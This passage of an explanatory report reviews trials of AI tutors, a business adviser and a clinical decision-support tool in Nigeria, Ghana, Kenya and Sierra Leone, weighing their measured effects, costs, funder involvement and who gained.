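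Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers had three days of training. They opened each session by giving the chatbot a prepared instruction to act as a tutor and not just give answers, then walked around to keep pupils on task. The internet connection, which came through routers and mobile signals, often failed, as did the electricity, but pupils could still use the chatbot in most sessions.

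At the end, pupils who had won a place scored 0.23 SD higher in English than those who had not. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, they were 0.31 SD ahead. The English result is more informative, because pupils who had spent six weeks using a chatbot would be expected to know more about AI. They also scored 0.21 SD higher in the ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered the whole year's work and which the researchers had not designed. Mindspark, the adaptive software in the Delhi trial, did not produce a similar gain in the school mathematics exam.

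The comparison pupils had no after-school sessions, so the 0.23 SD gain reflects both the chatbot and up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, and the trial cannot separate the two. Extra time does not guarantee a gain, as Delhi's ordinary after-school tutoring showed, but that tutoring was far too advanced for most pupils, and the English sessions in Benin City may not have been.

De Simone and colleagues calculate that the programme delivered the equivalent of 3.2 years of ordinary schooling per $100. They also estimate that pupils gained the equivalent of 1.5 to 2 years, which implies that the six-week programme cost roughly $50 to $60 a pupil in schools that already had computers. That is more than low-income countries spend on a primary pupil in a year.

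Their forecast for a longer programme deserves less trust. Each extra day of attendance was associated with a gain of 0.031 SD, from which they predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD for a full school year. The upper figure requires about 70 sessions, with the last adding as much as the first. It would be about ten times the gain that Rajasthan's schools got from 18 months of Mindspark. Pupils who came more often were probably keener, so attendance may not have caused all of the difference.

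The prepared instructions may have mattered a good deal. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Turkey by Bastani and co-authors, which found that a chatbot could improve pupils' mathematics but could also harm their learning when they used it as a crutch. Results were better when the chatbot had instructions designed to protect learning.

### A maths tutor on a phone in Ghana

Rori is a mathematics tutor that pupils message by phone. In a trial by Henkel and co-authors, which De Simone and colleagues summarise, Ghanaian pupils had access to a phone for one hour a week and worked through the exercises on their own. Their mathematics scores improved by 0.36 SD more than those of pupils without access.

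This effect is larger than either chatbot trial found, and it took less equipment, although gains on different tests are not directly comparable. The programme supplied the phone and set aside the time. Adults did not have to lead the pupils through a topic, as the teachers in Benin City did. The trial most resembles the one in Malawi, where pupils borrowed phones that could open only Wikipedia. In both trials the device had one use, so pupils could not spend the hour on Facebook.

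Rori runs on WhatsApp, so a pupil with only the kind of phone that most M-PESA customers first used could not use it. Africa Practice, a consultancy, describes Rori as working on "basic phones", which is true in the sense that it needs little data and works on a cheap handset.

### Business advice in Kenya

The education trials all provided a device and a set time to use it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Kenya that came closer to providing access alone. In 2023 the researchers used Facebook adverts to recruit 640 owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet shops. Half of them, chosen by lottery, got a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got links to a standard business guide,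 which earlier research suggests few people read. Both groups also received regular reminders to use what they had been given.

The researchers asked about profits and revenue in four surveys over the next two months. On average the adviser had no clear effect, with an estimated gain of 0.05 SD and a plausible range from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16.

The average combined two opposite results. In a comparison planned in advance, the adviser raised performance by 0.19 SD, or about 15 per cent, among owners whose businesses were doing better than the median, and lowered it by 0.09 SD, or nearly 10 per cent, among those doing worse. The loss is better established, because it was still statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, while the gain narrowly missed the usual threshold.

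In a 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that the weaker owners did worse because they had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead reports that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but carried out different suggestions. For example, one owner might cut prices, which is standard advice and can easily lose money, while another might rent out new gaming accessories that customers wanted. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), a summary for managers, the same researchers write that weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it.

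That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effects. The lottery decided who got the adviser, but people chose which suggestions to follow, and the researchers inferred the reason afterwards from chat records and surveys. The data had earlier supported a different explanation.

The "weaker" owners were generally educated. According to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues, 90 per cent of participants had at least started college, their average age was 26, and 36 per cent already used ChatGPT every week. So the trial suggests that general schooling does not protect people from bad business advice. It provides little evidence about a market trader who left school at ten. Such a trader might gain more because nobody else offers any advice, or lose more for the same reason the weaker owners did.

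### A second opinion in Nairobi clinics

In much of Kenya, patients at a local clinic see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no doctor to consult. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check these officers' work. As an officer types notes into the patient's electronic record, a model from OpenAI automatically checks the notes and shows warnings about possible problems, with the most serious in red. The officer is free to ignore them.

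Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. According to Devex, officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better with the tool in a randomised trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They followed about 9,300 patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, which a panel of experts confirmed.

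Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Either difference could be due to chance. The range of likely effects runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

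Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. The absolute benefit must be modest, since only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure. But the trial does not rule out 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be a large share of those 20. The researchers estimate that detecting modest changes in rare outcomes, such as deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients.

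Such a trial can miss a benefit to an individual patient, because one case among a few thousand would barely change the figures. Michigan Public (2026), an American radio station, interviewed a clinical officer named Njeri who had heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and sent the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited AI Consult and said that on any other day "that child would have just gone home".

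The officers' written work did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 records, the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 71 per cent higher with the tool, and diagnoses and notes were better too. The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 per cent. Officers followed the advice fully in only about 20 per cent of these cases and partly in 57 per cent. The experts thought 72 per cent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were not justified.

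The tool gave sound advice, but much of it went unused. Nobody rewarded officers for acting on it or checked whether they did. Prescribing barely changed, and officers with the tool were as likely as the others to give antibiotics to patients with a fever. This resembles the attendance records in Indian clinics, where accurate information did little unless somebody acted on it. Penda's officers were busy rather than refusing to do their jobs, though, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool.

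Computing for the tool cost 4 cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, perhaps because officers chose cheaper ones, so the tool may have paid for itself even without making anyone healthier. This comparison excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

### Pilots that measure interest

Several other projects have given poor or isolated users chatbots but have not yet shown what the chatbots achieve. *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* (GiveDirectly, 2026) describes a pilot in rural Rwanda. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor families cash, usually about $1,000 each, offered 832 recipients a ChatGPT-based chatbot on WhatsApp with no limits on what they could ask. The 21,000 messages average about 25 per person offered the service. Most recipients already used WhatsApp, so a chatbot can reach some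 very poor villagers through phones they already have. The number of messages does not show whether recipients spent their money better or earned more.

*Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field pilot in Cameroon that compared teacher training through a WhatsApp chatbot with an online alternative. The researchers chose WhatsApp because websites and official platforms can exclude teachers who mainly use the internet through a messaging app.

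Governments have begun to use AI in the same way for their own staff. EdTech Hub describes a WhatsApp chatbot that gives officials in Sierra Leone's education ministry figures such as the number of teachers or pupils. An engineer from Sierra Leone built it with the ministry's team, who had asked for a chatbot after discussing the problems they faced. That is a better start than most e-government projects had, but a trial would have to test whether having the figures changes officials' decisions. Similarly, Kenyan maize growers have shown that a chatbot can deliver farming advice, but it is harder to establish whether it raises harvests, which also depend on seed, fertiliser and rain.

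### What came with the AI

The table sets out the five trials that measured an outcome.

| Trial | What came with the AI | Use | Average effect | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Sierra Leone, 8 weeks | Devices, a day of teacher training, a monitor in each school; no extra lesson time | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | +0.26 SD in mathematics | Mostly pupils already strong in mathematics |
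| Copilot, Nigeria, 6 weeks | Three days of teacher training, supervision, up to 18 extra hours; schools had their own computers | 72% attendance | +0.23 SD in English | All groups, but most for girls, stronger pupils and better-off pupils |
| Rori, Ghana | A phone and an hour a week to use it | One hour a week | +0.36 SD in mathematics | – |
| Business adviser, Kenya, 2 months | Reminders; owners used their own phones and data | Weaker and stronger owners both asked for advice | No clear effect | Stronger owners, perhaps; weaker owners lost |
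| AI Consult, Kenya, 12 weeks | Nothing new; clinics had computers, records and staff | Officers followed 77% of reviewed alerts at least in part | No clear effect on patients; better notes | No difference between groups of patients |

These results seem at first to repeat the hardware pattern. The three programmes that set aside a time and a device for a particular subject raised test scores, while the business adviser, which people could use whenever and however they liked, had no effect on average. In that respect the successful AI trials are much more like Mindspark than One Laptop per Child, and they are not evidence that handing out chatbot accounts improves schools.

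The comparison is flawed, however, because a mathematics test measures more or less directly what a tutor teaches, while profits also depend on customers and competitors, and a patient's recovery depends on the illness and on whether the patient takes the medicine. AI might have looked better in the schools because test scores are easier to raise than profits. The laptops did not raise test scores, so this cannot be the whole explanation, but it could account for some of the difference between the AI trials.

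A cleaner test would give one group the AI alone, another the AI with training and supervision, and a third the supervision without the AI. None of the trials in the table did this. The Gemini trial comes nearest, because teachers of both groups had the same training and pupils spent the same time on mathematics. Its effect must therefore come from the combination of the chatbot, the devices and the new form of lesson, with monitors there to keep them working.

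The monitors are a reason for caution about expansion. The twelve schools had one each, and no government is likely to pay for that across a whole country. In Rajasthan, use of the software fell by half when each lab assistant had to cover three or four schools.

### Whether AI replaces skill or rewards it

Comparing who gains from AI helps to show whether it replaces missing skill or amplifies existing skill, as Toyama's theory predicts. Three of the trials report results by initial ability or performance, and in all three the stronger participants benefited more. In Sierra Leone the weaker pupils gained almost nothing, and in Kenya the weaker business owners ended up worse off.

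Results in Nigeria were more mixed. Pupils at every level of earlier performance made significant gains, but the best pupils and those from better-off homes gained most. Girls started behind boys and gained more. A chatbot may help pupils more if they are behind because they have little chance to ask questions in a crowded class than if they are behind for lack of ability.

Weaker pupils kept pace with stronger ones in the Delhi trial of Mindspark, so software does not always favour the strong. One difference from a chatbot is that Mindspark tested each child and chose the next exercise, whereas a chatbot user has to type a question, read the reply and decide what to do with it. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials in a university course, argues more generally that the effect depends on who bears the "judgement burden", the work of deciding whether to trust an AI's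 output. Stronger learners should gain most when learners do this work themselves, and weaker learners should benefit too when a tutor checks the material beforehand. The study also notes that researchers have not yet identified which feature of an AI programme makes it narrow or widen gaps.

The idea fits the Kenyan businesses well but the Gemini trial less well, since teachers there wrote the opening questions and pupils rarely had to judge a finished answer. Reading ability may explain more. A 13-year-old who reads English poorly will struggle with a written tutor, however good its mathematics is. If so, spoken lessons or local languages might help weaker pupils more than a more capable tutor would.

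Each of these results compares people within one trial, but the strongest argument that AI can substitute for skill is about differences between places. A country with few trained teachers could gain more from an AI tutor than a country with many, even if the best pupils in each class gain most. This could have been true in the Sierra Leonean trial. Testing it requires trying the same tool in richer and poorer schools. Google says it is running a series of such trials in several countries, and these could provide the comparison if they use similar lessons and tests.

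The Nairobi clinics raise a different problem for the substitution argument. Experts judged AI Consult's advice mostly sound, but officers often did not follow it. A model can have the skill a clinic lacks, but patients benefit only if the person treating them uses it.

### Short trials and interested parties

All of these effects were measured over short periods. The Gemini trial lasted eight weeks, the Nigerian one six, and the Kenyan business surveys ended two months after owners got the adviser. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that pupils rushed to class for Gemini lessons, which may partly have been excitement about something new. In Lima, children's use of their new laptops fell by more than half within months. Short trials could also understate the benefits, because teachers who have used a tool for a year should be better at fitting it into lessons. None of these trials can show whether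 pupils still knew more a year later.

Companies and programme designers took part in most of the research. Google supplied the chatbot, helped to design the trial and led the writing of the report, and its charitable arm and the Gates Foundation helped to pay for the work. OpenAI staff co-wrote the first Penda study, and Penda employees co-wrote the paper on the randomised trial. The Nigerian team evaluated a World Bank programme for the World Bank. Companies may also be more willing to publish successes than failures, which would make the published trials look better than the typical trial.

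Google took precautions by registering its analysis in advance and leaving the testing to outsiders. Some pupils moved in or out during the term, and only 1,423 took both tests, but the AEA RCT Registry records no link between dropping out and having Gemini. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who check research for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure in the Nigerian study, which rules out arithmetical errors but does not test the design. The least favourable evidence came from organisations involved in the trials. Google published the result that weak pupils gained little, and Penda took part in a trial that found no clear benefit for its patients.

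The participants were unusual too. The Kenyan business owners had to be on Facebook to see the advert. The Nigerian pupils were volunteers from schools with computer labs, although their earlier marks were not consistently better than those of pupils who did not apply. Penda runs urban clinics with regular audits and feedback, so AI probably had less room to improve care there than it would in a remote government clinic. But a remote clinic might lack the computer needed to show the AI's advice and the drugs needed to follow it.

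AI models have improved a great deal since these trials. The Kenyan adviser and the Nigerian tutor used versions of GPT-4, the clinics used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and the Gemini trial switched to a newer model partway through. Stronger models should give fewer wrong answers, and one that asked a struggling shopkeeper about costs before suggesting a discount might not have done the harm that the Kenyan adviser did. Better models would have made less difference in Nairobi, where experts judged more than nine in ten of the serious warnings to be sound but officers fully followed two in ten.
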